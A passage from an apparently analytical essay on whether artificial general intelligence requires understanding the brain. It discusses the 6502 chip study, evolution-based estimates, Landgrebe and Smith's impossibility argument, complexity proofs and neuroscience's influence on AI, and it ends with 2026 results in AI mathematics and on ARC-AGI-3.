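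The test was a little unfair to neuroscience. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games, so Jonas and Kording studied the chip only as each game started up. They said the results would have meant more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, and they warned against generalising too freely from processors to brains. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) argues that artificial networks are more appropriate test systems.

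Even so, the result gives reason to doubt that more data will explain the brain. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) concludes from it that a complete wiring diagram shows which parts can influence each other but not what the system computes. This also qualifies the view that worm research mainly lacks data. Better data might be enough to build a working simulation of the worm, as they were for the chip, but biologists might still be unable to explain how the worm works.

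The result is much less discouraging for designers. A small team designed the 6502 in a few years. They started with the functions they wanted and chose transistors to perform them, so they never had to infer a function from a mass of parts. The failure of neuroscience's methods on the finished chip is not evidence of how hard it was to build.

A defender of Allen and Greaves can reply that the chip's designers understood the theory of logic and computer architecture, and that AGI might need an equally good theory of cognition. Jonas and Kording thought better theories would have helped, since someone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for them. The chip is therefore a counterexample to the claim that designers must first reverse-engineer something, but not to the claim that they need a theory.

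### Birds and aeroplanes

Inventors built aeroplanes without fully understanding birds, and people often cite this against the claim that designing intelligence requires understanding the brain. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* recounts that Allen and Greaves used a bird to make the opposite point, arguing that a complete diagram of its anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight. That is correct, but inventors did not have to simulate a bird to build an aeroplane.

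Kokotajlo argues in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021) that the brain's complexity is almost no evidence that powerful AI will be hard to build, because evolution would have made brains complicated even if a simple design could do the same work. Suppose a simple network would be enough if it were ten times the size of a brain and trained for ten times as long. People with such brains would need far more food, would hardly fit through the birth canal, and would risk dying during a much longer childhood. Evolution would still favour a smaller brain full of instincts and special tricks, so neuroscientists would find much the same complexity whether AGI was near or distant.

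Kokotajlo also guessed that the power-to-weight ratio of engines had held flight back, and then had an assistant collect historical data. The ratio had improved steadily, and powered flight arrived about when engines matched bird muscle. He compares this with AI, where he thinks the main limits may be network size and training length.

The history of flight also contains some evidence for the other side. According to *Brains, Planes, Blimps, and Algorithms*, the Wright brothers spent a lot of time studying birds, helped develop simple models of lift, and tested them in wind tunnels. Kokotajlo replies that such insights determined who would fly first, while engines determined the decade in which it happened. That fits his data, but flight is only one case, and he himself calls it weak evidence. The Wrights needed some theory, but they did not need to know how feathers or muscles work, and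 a comprehensive theory of flapping flight was still missing more than a century later.

Kokotajlo thinks a sceptic who argues from the brain should name a property of brains, show that powerful AI needs it, and show that engineers will not find it soon even with bigger networks and more training. Learning from little data is a reasonable candidate. An AI that needed far more experience than a person to learn how to run a company would make many expensive mistakes, and the world might change before it had finished learning. Kokotajlo thinks this argument has the right form, though he doubts some of its factual claims. He suspects that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that aeroplanes would need a bird's energy efficiency and its control in the air. Aeroplanes turned out not to need the efficiency, and inventors soon worked out how to control them in the air.

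The worm argument does not meet this standard. The worm is mysterious, but the argument includes no example of anything in the worm that AGI would need.

### What evolution managed without a theory

The Wright brothers and the designers of the 6502 microprocessor had theories to work from, but evolution produced human intelligence without one. The philosopher David Chalmers has argued that if a mechanical process could do this, people can probably do it too, and before long.

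Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out a problem with inferring that intelligence is easy to design from the fact that it evolved. Even if intelligence were so hard to evolve that it appeared on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, everyone who wondered about the question would still live on a planet where it had appeared. People would therefore observe that evolution had succeeded whether success was nearly certain or extremely unlikely.

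The strength of this objection depends on how observers should reason about their own existence, which is unsettled. One common approach favours theories that imply more observers, and so favours the view that intelligence evolves easily. Under other approaches, researchers have to examine details such as whether similar abilities evolved more than once. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence is consistent with intelligence being exceptionally hard to evolve, but that it rules out many particular reasons for thinking so and should raise our confidence that human-level AI is feasible.

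The objection that evolution may have been very lucky matters for timelines, because a search that needed enormous luck might take engineers an extremely long time. But it doesn't show that designing intelligence requires understanding the brain, since evolution produced brains without any understanding of how they work, even if it took great luck.

Repeating evolution on a computer would be absurdly expensive, though. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that about 10^25 neurons are alive at any time, mostly in insects and other small animals. A detailed model neuron needs about 10^10 operations per second. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, a computer would have to run a billion times faster than life:

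10^25 × 10^10 × 10^9 = 10^44 operations per second

Shulman and Bostrom give 10^31 operations per second as the lower end of their range for the computing power needed to simulate the evolution of nervous systems. But the least demanding neuron model they describe needs about one operation per second per neuron, which would raise the lower end to 10^34. The fastest supercomputer at the time reached 10^16. Engineers could greatly reduce the computation needed by selecting only for intelligence, which evolution did not do, but Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether the reduction would be a factor of 10^5 or 10^25.

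The roboticist Alan Winfield, in *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, estimates the energy instead, multiplying the number of generations by the population and by the energy needed to simulate and test one individual. He starts with a simulated robot that has about as many artificial neurons as the nematode, which uses about 9 joules an hour. Scaling this up to a human brain, he estimates the energy for one individual at about 0.1 exajoules (10^17 joules). He then multiplies by a million, a figure he calls very optimistic, to cover generations, populations, other species and failed attempts. The result is 100,000 exajoules, or nearly 200 years of humanity's energy use at the 2010 rate.

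Nearly every number in this calculation is a guess, as Winfield largely admits. But even if his estimate was too high by a factor of 1,000, one attempt to evolve AGI this way would use more than two months of the world's energy.

### Training as a search

Engineers who train a neural network are also searching, but they have a much better method than evolution. They choose the form of the network, a set of examples and a way to measure error, and they start with random weights. A program then calculates how the error would change if each weight were slightly higher, and adjusts every weight accordingly:

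new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

A network with one weight can learn to turn an input of 2 into an output of 6. If the weight starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error is −16, so with a step size of 0.1 the weight rises to 2.6 and the output to 5.2. After another step the output is 5.84. The weight approaches 3, although nobody programmed the network to multiply by 3. Training a large language model involves the same kind of adjustment to billions of weights.

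An animal's survival or death is a single result for its whole genome and does not show which genes should change. The slope calculation used in training shows which way to change every weight at once. The amount of computation needed to repeat evolution is therefore a poor guide to the amount needed for training.

Training also lets researchers build systems that they cannot explain. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) cites the observation that researchers can simulate artificial networks completely, but most would readily accept that they do not understand these networks. Allen and Greaves thought that software of this kind would first require a deep understanding of cognition, but they were wrong about every cognitive ability that training has produced so far.

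A critic can still object that searches do not work without good choices by engineers. For example, the form of the network was decisive when Beniaguev and colleagues trained networks to imitate a neuron. Some of the ideas behind such choices came from biology, although Olin-Ammentorp (2025) notes in *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* that many modern advances have no clear parallel in biology. Engineers therefore need to know something about learning, but far less than a science of the brain would involve.

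Language models learn from text that people wrote, so the critic can rightly add that nobody has really built them from scratch. Learning from this text probably makes the search much easier than evolution's was. But using the products of human brains does not require anyone to know how those brains work.

A better objection is that training improves only what engineers can measure. Winfield compares computing power to the marble for a cathedral, which is useless without a design and the knowledge of how to build it. He expected AGI to need new theories of intelligence and development, and he emphasized the human ability to apply learning to completely different problems. Training can supply much of the design, but only if some score rises as the system gets closer to the goal. If an essential ability had no such score, engineers might have to learn how it works from the brain. This version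 of the necessity reading would meet Kokotajlo's standard, and its defenders would have to say which ability they mean.

People who cannot explain a system will struggle to predict where it will fail. Thompson's circuit worked on one chip but behaved differently on a supposedly identical one. This is a good reason to understand an AGI before relying on it, but it does not prevent anyone from building one first.

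## Claims that minds or living systems cannot be reproduced in software

If these claims mean that no program could ever have general intelligence, then AGI is out of reach however much biologists learn about the brain. Engineers can train systems they do not understand, but that would not help, because those systems are still programs.

### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

A detailed case for this comes from Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, a book from 2022. Jobst Landgrebe founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher. Saba (2022), in a review with the same title, thought theirs was perhaps the strongest argument anyone had made against human-level AI. In simplified form, it runs:

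1. An AGI needs intelligence at least comparable to a human's.
2. The only way to engineer this is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
6. So AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics, but they claim that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons and compare it to a perpetual motion machine. They also claim that no machine will ever match the general cognitive performance of a crow.

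In a complex system, as Landgrebe and Smith (2026) describe it in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, the parts depend on one another, several forces act on them at once, and the system never settles into equilibrium. Its behaviour depends on context, and it evolves, so no fixed set of possible states describes it permanently. A car engine, for which engineers can write equations, is complicated but not complex in this sense. Landgrebe and Smith count all organisms and all of inanimate nature as complex systems.

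Complex systems are a very broad category that includes the weather, which meteorologists can forecast a few days ahead, and the minimal cell, whose average doubling time a 2026 model matched to within about two minutes. Landgrebe and Smith allow for partial models like these, so premise 4 must mean that no model captures everything a complex system does. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, calls the claim that AI cannot adequately model complex systems the linchpin of the book. That claim may well be true of brains, but it would make AGI impossible only if AGI needs a complete model of a brain.

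### From predicting a person to matching one

Premise 3 is reasonable for emulations, since an emulation of a person has to behave as that person would. But AGI only has to match human abilities, and engineers may be able to build a system that does so without being able to predict a person's behavior, just as they built cars without being able to predict the behavior of horses.

Premise 2 is meant to close this gap by claiming that emulation is the only route. But engineers trained language models without emulating anyone's nervous system. Landgrebe and Smith also accept that AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, was a "stunning achievement", and DeepMind built it without modeling a Go player's brain. They reply that AlphaGo's method works only in confined settings with fixed rules, whereas people cope with situations that keep changing.

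### Learning from the past in a changing world

Landgrebe and Smith use the idea of *ergodicity* to explain why machines could not cope with such situations. In an ergodic process, the average over a long time in one case equals the average over all cases at one moment. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble described by the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player's money is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. A player who starts with £100 has £105 on average after one round, but a win followed by a loss leaves £90, a fall of about 5% per round. The average over all players keeps growing while almost every player's money shrinks towards zero.

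Machine learning normally assumes that the situations a system meets after training come from the same distribution as its training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic and keeps producing situations outside that distribution, so good results in training do not guarantee good performance later.

However, some non-ergodic processes are easy to learn. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random, one with two heads and the other with two tails, and tosses it forever. Averaged over many picks, half the tosses are heads, but any one series is all heads or all tails. The process is therefore non-ergodic, yet anyone who has seen one toss can predict the rest. Landgrebe and Smith say that simple examples do not generalise to real complex systems. That is fair, but it means non-ergodicity alone does not make a system unlearnable.

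A system can also succeed without a guarantee that it will. People often cope with the future even though nothing guarantees that their experience will prepare them for it. Landgrebe and Smith write that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and call this ability intelligence. If so, at least one physical system copes with a changing world without a complete mathematical model of it, and Landgrebe and Smith need to explain why a computer could not do the same. For this reason, a commenter on Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, a reader's review of their book, asked whether the argument proves too much. The reviewer was also unconvinced, and considered it an open question whether some mathematics could fully model complex systems.

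Another reply to Landgrebe and Smith is that, under the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system, including a brain. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is a conjecture and that the simulation would require the starting state of about 10^26 particles. That requirement is a good reason to doubt that anyone will copy a brain particle by particle. They add that even an exact simulation would follow only one possible course of events and could not forecast its surroundings. But a person has the same limits, and an exact simulation of a capable person would be an AGI.

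Landgrebe and Smith do make a prediction that AI results could contradict. They expect machines to fail on tests that use new material, held back from training and continually renewed, because machines cannot cope with sequences absent from their training data. They have good reason to distrust some older tests. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, as well as signs that models had memorised some solutions. (Memorised solutions make a model look better than it is, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct answers, which makes it look worse.)

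ARC-AGI-3 is closer to the test Landgrebe and Smith propose, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it even with the standard set-up. AI systems have also proved theorems that nobody had proved before, so those proofs cannot have been in their training data. Both results count heavily against the prediction. Landgrebe and Smith could still object that games and mathematics have fixed rules. That objection would be answered if a system did an unscripted job among people for months as well as a person would, but no such result exists yet.

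### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues grant that thinking may be a form of computation and that AGI is possible in principle. But they claim to have proved that creating AGI by learning from data would take an astronomical amount of time and data.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data on human behaviour and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Each item of data pairs a situation *s* with something a person might do in it. For each situation, a set Bₛ of the possible behaviours B counts as human-like. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit, that satisfies:

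P(A(s) is in Bₛ) ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the probability of choosing a human-like behaviour by chance. The number n is the length of the situation's description, and ε(n) is a small margin that may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If 4 out of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, n is 10, and the margin is 1/n², the program has to choose a human-like behaviour 5% of the time, rather than the 4% expected by chance. Ingenia only needs a non-negligible chance of finding such a program.

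The proof assumes that a fast method for this task exists and derives a contradiction. It uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, in which someone receives examples of inputs labelled 0 or 1. Either a short, fast program can predict every label, or no short program can do noticeably better than guessing, and the task is to find out which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is intractable, which means roughly that the time needed grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. But anyone with Ingenia's fast method could:

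1. treat the inputs as situations and the labels as behaviours, and run the method on them;
2. test the resulting program on new examples;
3. repeat this many times and keep the best program;
4. answer "perfect" if that program beats chance, and "chance" if it does not.

This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore conclude that no fast method exists, and that any AI systems made in the next few decades will be at best "decoys" that resemble human minds only superficially.

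### Why the proof does not rule out AGI

The problem is in step 1. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) points out that the labels in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow any pattern that a computer can generate quickly. Human behaviour is one highly structured pattern. When people play chess, for example, they mostly follow the rules. The proof shows that no fast method can learn *every* such pattern, which leaves open whether a fast method can learn human behaviour.

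Guerzhoy shows the flaw in the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a large collection that researchers use to test image recognition. The proof would then imply that a computer cannot learn to label those photographs, which neural networks learned to do in 2012. It would even imply that a computer cannot learn to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale.

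Learning methods succeed on particular problems because their design suits the data. A convolutional network, the type that succeeded on ImageNet, suits photographs because it detects the same small patterns all over an image. Nobody knows whether engineers will find an equally suitable design for everything people do, but the proof gives no reason to think they cannot.

Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is easy to learn. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that this particular pattern is hard to learn. Finding one part of human behaviour that is as hard to learn as the worst case may not be enough. For example, no program could learn to predict how a message will look after a person encrypts it with a secret random key, unless it had the key. But other people could not predict it either, so an AGI would not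 need to. The journal that published the original proof has since published Guerzhoy's objection.

A more general problem with applying such results to AI is that they mostly describe fully general solutions as problems grow without limit, as the forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* points out. Finding mathematical proofs is provably hard in this sense, yet mathematicians have proved plenty of individual theorems. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) notes that the hardness result covers an infinite number of cases.

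Evolution also poses a problem for this kind of argument. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) considers the claim that no physical process could produce human-level language in a feasible amount of time. Evolution did produce it, so either evolution was extraordinarily lucky or the problem is easier than it seems. Shulman and Bostrom's point about observers means that evolution could have been that lucky, but a proof that depends on such luck is much less persuasive.

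Experiments can test what van Rooij and colleagues infer from their theorem, though they cannot refute the theorem itself. Van Rooij and colleagues expect AI systems to stop seeming human-like whenever researchers test them rigorously, and to do worse as situations become more complex. A system that stayed human-like in rigorous tests as situations became more complex would count against this. Language models already do easily better than chance in everyday conversation, since random letters almost never form a sensible reply, but this is only partial evidence because van Rooij and colleagues allow for success in simple situations.

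### Whether brains compute

Van Rooij and colleagues grant that thinking may be computation, but some researchers do not. On 2 December 2026, in The Transmitter's *Brains aren't computational machines, so what are they?*, the psychologist Luiz Pessoa, the computational neuroscientist Xaq Pitkow and the philosopher Luis Favela debated whether and how brains compute, and whether "computation" is the right word for brain activity.

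Whether brains compute depends largely on what "compute" means. Brains clearly compute if the word means turning inputs into useful outputs in a systematic way. If it means applying rules to symbols one step at a time, they do not obviously compute, since the voltages in neurons change continuously and the brain constantly interacts with the body.

Whether the brain computes does not settle whether a computer can match its abilities. A digital watch uses computation to show the time, which a sundial does without computing. Similarly, computers routinely solve the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which describe ions crossing a membrane, even if that process is not itself computation.

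To rule out AGI, a critic would have to add that some human ability cannot come from computation. Kirkpatrick (2025) comes close to this in *Minding the gap between artificial and human computers*, arguing that mathematicians deliberately made the theory of computability narrower than human thought, and that devices would need a new kind of computing to replicate people. Kirkpatrick's first example is that neurons do more than transistors. This is true, but about 1,000 simple units were enough to imitate a detailed model of a neuron, and computers can simulate those units. The second is that mathematicians prove theorems that lie outside the logic of artificial computers. But if mathematicians do this by adopting stronger assumptions, programmers can give a computer the same assumptions.

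An AI system that matched people at all cognitive work would refute the claim that software cannot reproduce human abilities, even if neuroscientists concluded that brains do not compute. No system has clearly done this yet, but each new ability that engineers produce in software leaves fewer that might be beyond computation.

### Quantum effects in microtubules

The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that software cannot reproduce mathematical insight. His argument starts from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Penrose argued that mathematicians can see that some of these statements are true, so their insight cannot come from following such rules. Guerzhoy interprets him as allowing that thought may be a computational process in some sense, but not one that an ordinary computer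 could carry out.

Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff proposed a physical basis for this in microtubules, the tiny protein tubes that form part of a cell's internal skeleton. In their theory, quantum states in the microtubules of neurons collapse in a way that no computer can reproduce, and these collapses produce conscious thought.

The usual objection to the first part is that the relevant statements are true only if the rules are consistent. Mathematicians cannot be sure that their own reasoning is consistent, and they make mistakes. The theorem does not rule out a computer making the same fallible judgement.

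The main objection to the second part is that brains are warm and wet, which destroys delicate quantum states very quickly. In 2000, the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that such states in microtubules would last about 10^-13 seconds, roughly ten billion times too short to affect a neuron's spike. Hameroff and colleagues disputed his assumptions and calculated much longer times. Even if they were right, ordinary quantum effects would not stop software from reproducing a mind, because a conventional computer can simulate them, although often very slowly. The theory needs a new kind of physics that no computer can simulate, and nobody has found any evidence of it.

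Experiments could support Penrose and Hameroff by showing that long-lived quantum states in microtubules change how neurons fire and that no computation could reproduce the effect, but they have not shown this. AI systems that prove new theorems are evidence against the idea that mathematical discovery needs a special process in neurons, but not against the idea that consciousness needs one.

### Consciousness and ability

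Some arguments against conscious machines are compatible with AGI. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness may depend on being alive. He holds that a brain's predictions serve mainly to keep a body alive, and that what a brain does may be inseparable from the living cells that do it. A computer simulation of a storm does not make anything wet, and a simulation of a brain might likewise not be conscious. But Seth distinguishes intelligence from consciousness, and thinks machines could become more intelligent without becoming conscious.

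If Seth is right, an AGI might do everything that people can do at work without experiencing anything. That would matter a great deal for how people should treat it, but it would still be an AGI, because the definition covers only what a system can do. His argument would bear on AGI only if some cognitive ability required consciousness, in which case machines without consciousness would keep failing at tasks that use that ability. Nobody has identified such a task. A computer convincingly shown to be conscious would refute the view that consciousness requires life, but there is no agreed test for consciousness in a machine, so no existing AI result supports or refutes that view.

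## What neuroscience has given AI and what AI has done without it

None of these arguments shows that software cannot match human abilities. Ignorance of biology could still limit AI if engineers depended on neuroscientists for ideas. In that case, we would expect AI to have advanced mainly after discoveries about the brain. Some early methods did follow such discoveries, but the fastest progress came later and drew on them much less.

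### What AI borrowed from the brain

In 1943, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described the neuron as a switch that fires when enough of its inputs are active. They showed that networks of these switches can carry out logical operations. They needed very little biology for this, only that neurons connect to one another and either fire or stay silent. According to The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, their paper was the only one John von Neumann cited in his 1945 report on the design of digital computers.

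The Algorithmic Bridge's newsletter essay *Why AI Is Doomed Without Neuroscience* objects that deep learning still uses essentially the same artificial neuron. The objection is mostly fair. Modern units have graded outputs and trainable weights, but they still lack dendrites and ion channels.

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, from the late 1950s, could learn. After each mistake, it adjusted its weights:

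new weight = old weight + step size × (correct output − actual output) × input

If the unit gives 0 when the answer is 1, Rosenblatt's rule raises the weight of every active input, so the unit is more likely to fire next time. The idea that learning changes the strength of connections came from the study of the brain. Rosenblatt's rule trains only one layer of units. To train several, engineers use backpropagation, which calculates the slope of the error for every weight. Brains almost certainly don't learn in exactly this way, since error signals would have to travel backwards through connections that mirror the forward ones.

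Convolutional networks owe more to biology. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that some cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to an edge at a particular angle in one small part of the scene, while others respond to the same edge anywhere in a somewhat larger area. Engineers copied this arrangement by alternating layers that detect small patterns with layers that pool the results from nearby positions. They also gave each detector the same weights at every position, although the brain has no obvious way to keep separate synapses identical. Connecting every pixel of a 100-by-100 image to each of 10,000 units takes 100 million weights, while a detector for one 3-by-3 pattern needs only nine because it reuses them at every position.

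Reinforcement learning came largely from psychology, where experiments suggested that animals learn when a reward surprises them. In temporal-difference learning, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton published in 1988, a program predicts its future reward and learns from the error δ in its prediction:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward the program has just received, V is the future reward it predicts in a given situation, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose the program predicts a final reward of 1. If the reward arrives, δ is 0 and the prediction stays the same. If it doesn't, δ is −1 and the prediction falls.

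*Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (Zador, Richards and colleagues, 2022) includes recordings of neurons among the inspirations for reinforcement learning. But the paper it cites for this appeared in 1997, nine years after Sutton's, and argued that dopamine neurons signal the kind of prediction error Sutton had already described, so in this case AI helped to explain the brain rather than the reverse.

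All the biology that engineers needed for these methods had been published by the early 1970s. Convolutional networks did not succeed on ImageNet until 2012, and the main change by then was that labelled photographs and computing power had become more plentiful.

### Transformers and training at scale

In the mid-2010s, engineers working on language mostly used recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and carry a memory forward, somewhat as a brain does. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design on which modern language models are based. It compares all the words in a passage with one another. For each word, it scores how relevant the others are and turns the scores into shares:

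share of word j = e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the case because it is too big", the network might give "trophy" a score of 2 and "case" a score of 0 for the word "it". If we ignore the other words, "trophy" then gets 88% of the weight and "case" gets 12%. The network updates its representation of "it" with a mixture of information from the two words in those proportions. Nobody writes the scores by hand, because training sets the parameters that produce them.

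Engineers call this step attention, and Zador and colleagues describe networks that use it as loosely inspired by attention in the brain. The Transmitter disputes the resemblance. The step multiplies one set of activities by another, which is awkward to do with neurons, and it has little to do with expectation or deliberate focus. A transformer also does not track time internally. It labels each word with its position, and its only working memory is the text itself, which gets longer with every word it produces. Any inspiration from the brain came from neuroscience research of the 1990s, not from later discoveries.

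Dropping the recurrent memory made training much easier. In a recurrent network, the error signal has to pass back through every earlier step and tends to fade or explode on the way. Transformers avoid this, so engineers could make them very large and train them on a large part of the internet. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to the results of such training:

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

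N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. As N and D grow, the error falls towards a minimum of E. A company can increase both N and D by buying chips and collecting text, without learning anything new about neurons.

AI companies have since added a lot of reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. So AI still uses ideas from animal psychology, but researchers borrowed them long ago.

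### The case that AI still needs neuroscience

Zador and 26 colleagues, including the deep learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, argued that AI would advance faster if it drew on what neuroscientists now know. They pointed out that AI could beat anyone at chess, but no machine could walk to a shelf, take down the chess set and lay out the pieces. They thought that the circuits animals use to sense and move already contained the basic ingredients of intelligence, such as flexibility and the ability to generalise from few observations, and that abstract reasoning came later and depended on those circuits.

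They therefore proposed an *embodied Turing test*, in which an artificial animal has to behave like a real one. Alan Turing's original test requires a machine to hold a conversation that a judge cannot tell from a human's. In the new test, an artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees. Researchers would start with worms and flies, then move on to fish, rodents and eventually primates, working mostly in simulation.

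The essay in The Algorithmic Bridge compares the science of intelligence with physics before Newton, and calls it a "fool's errand" to seek human-level AI through benchmarks, trial and error, and more data and computing power.

The Transmitter's essay argues instead that AI and neuroscience will keep diverging. Digital computers can easily do mathematical operations that neurons cannot, so engineers have little reason to limit themselves to what a brain could do. The essay also predicts that AI will offer more to neuroscience than neuroscience offers to AI.

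The two positions are closer than they look. Zador's group argued that neuroscience would speed AI up, a weaker claim than the necessity reading of the worm argument, and they wanted researchers to find out which of the brain's details engineers can ignore. An engineer following their plan might learn from how a worm finds food, but would not need to emulate the worm.

But their argument depended on a forecast. They reported that many AI researchers expected to need major new breakthroughs, and that a growing number doubted scaling would be enough. At the time, language models still failed at some fairly simple reasoning. If reasoning depends on the older skills of sensing and moving, models trained largely on text should have continued to struggle with it.

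### Using a connectome as a network design

Researchers can borrow from biology without understanding it by building an artificial network with an animal's wiring. They usually test this by comparing the real wiring with scrambled copies, and the real wiring often performs better. In *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026), a network with the fly's wiring learned to add and got 92.8% of new sums right, compared with 67.9% for randomly rewired networks. *What Survives on Real Drawings* (2026) used the wiring of the fly's visual system to match the hatching patterns on architectural drawings, and scrambling that wiring reduced accuracy from 86% to 54%.

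But an engineer needs to know whether a connectome beats designs unrelated to the brain, and the results on that question are much less impressive. For the drawings, the fly circuit added little to a trained conventional network. *Is Newborn Wiring Special?* (2026) found that human connectomes beat scrambled versions of themselves, but that an artificial graph matched to them in size and connection strength did as well or better. The graph was a standard type with mostly local links and a few random long ones.

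In *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026), networks with unrestricted random wiring scored highest on visual tasks. The fly's wiring outperformed only random networks limited to the same total length of wire. Its wiring is a sensible compromise for a brain that has to fit into a very small head, but a data centre has far more room.

The wiring of the nematode *C. elegans* has no special advantage. *The Whale That Outswam Evolution* (2026) applied an optimisation algorithm to networks based on the connectomes of six species, including *C. elegans*, and improved on the biological version in every task. This is not very surprising, since the original networks had not been tuned for those tasks. Other researchers built the nematode's movement circuit into artificial networks and found it a useful starting point. The circuit helped even without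 realistic neurons, and copying only the general statistics of its wiring also helped.

Comparisons with scrambled copies can also mislead, in either direction. Park (2026), in *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, evolved virtual foraging animals for 600 generations, some with a simplified fly connectome and some with randomised wiring. The two groups' average fitness over the run did not differ detectably, and the animals with the real wiring were slightly behind at the last test. But randomising had created a shortcut from smelling food to moving, by sending more than 10% of the smell system's output straight to the neurons that command movement, compared with 0.012% in the connectome.

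*When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) found a bias in favour of the real wiring, using the trained model of the fly's visual system. A mirror image of that wiring can in principle detect motion as well as the original does on videos turned upside down. But after 2,000 steps of retraining, its error was 5.71, barely better than the 5.77 of a network that always predicts no motion, so the training had failed to find a solution that existed. A scrambled network with good wiring might do badly for the same reason.

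### Results from late 2026

The forecast that AI would need to be more brain-like before it could reason has done badly. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had produced with the company's internal Claude models. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function closely tied to the prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code and several independent programs checked the proof. The communities certified it as correct the next day.

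Progress had been quick. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) had described a failed attempt at the Riemann hypothesis that still raised the proven minimum share of the zeta function's zeros that obey it from 41.6% to 67.2%.

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) links to a report that Alpöge guided Claude for months rather than simply asking for a proof. No one can yet explain the proof. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026). That article appeared in The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter that had earlier called scaling without a theory of intelligence a fool's errand.

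The Riemann hypothesis was one of many such problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often mathematicians' papers mention them, and counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in about six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. Much of this work needed little human guidance. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes how OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 problems and released full or partial solutions to 372 of them. These took about three hours of ordinary computing each, on average.

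Mathematics is unusually suitable for training because it has fixed rules and answers that a computer can check. ARC-AGI-3, which tests models in unfamiliar interactive environments, gives no rules in advance. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, the best models scored under 1%. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up. This set-up lets the model carry forward only the notes it selects, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the model's 99.9% score to OpenAI's own set-up. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard set-up and, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), 100% with OpenAI's.

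The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called Astra impressive. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he welcomed ARC Prize's finding that Astra writes itself a compact symbolic description of each new environment, an approach he had recommended for years. He did not accept the score as proof of AGI and expected Astra to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

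AI companies publish little about how they build their best models, so an idea from neuroscience may have helped somewhere. But AI models could do mathematics and work out the rules of unfamiliar games before neuroscientists had explained how people do these things, so designers did not need that explanation to produce at least these abilities.

### What brains still do better

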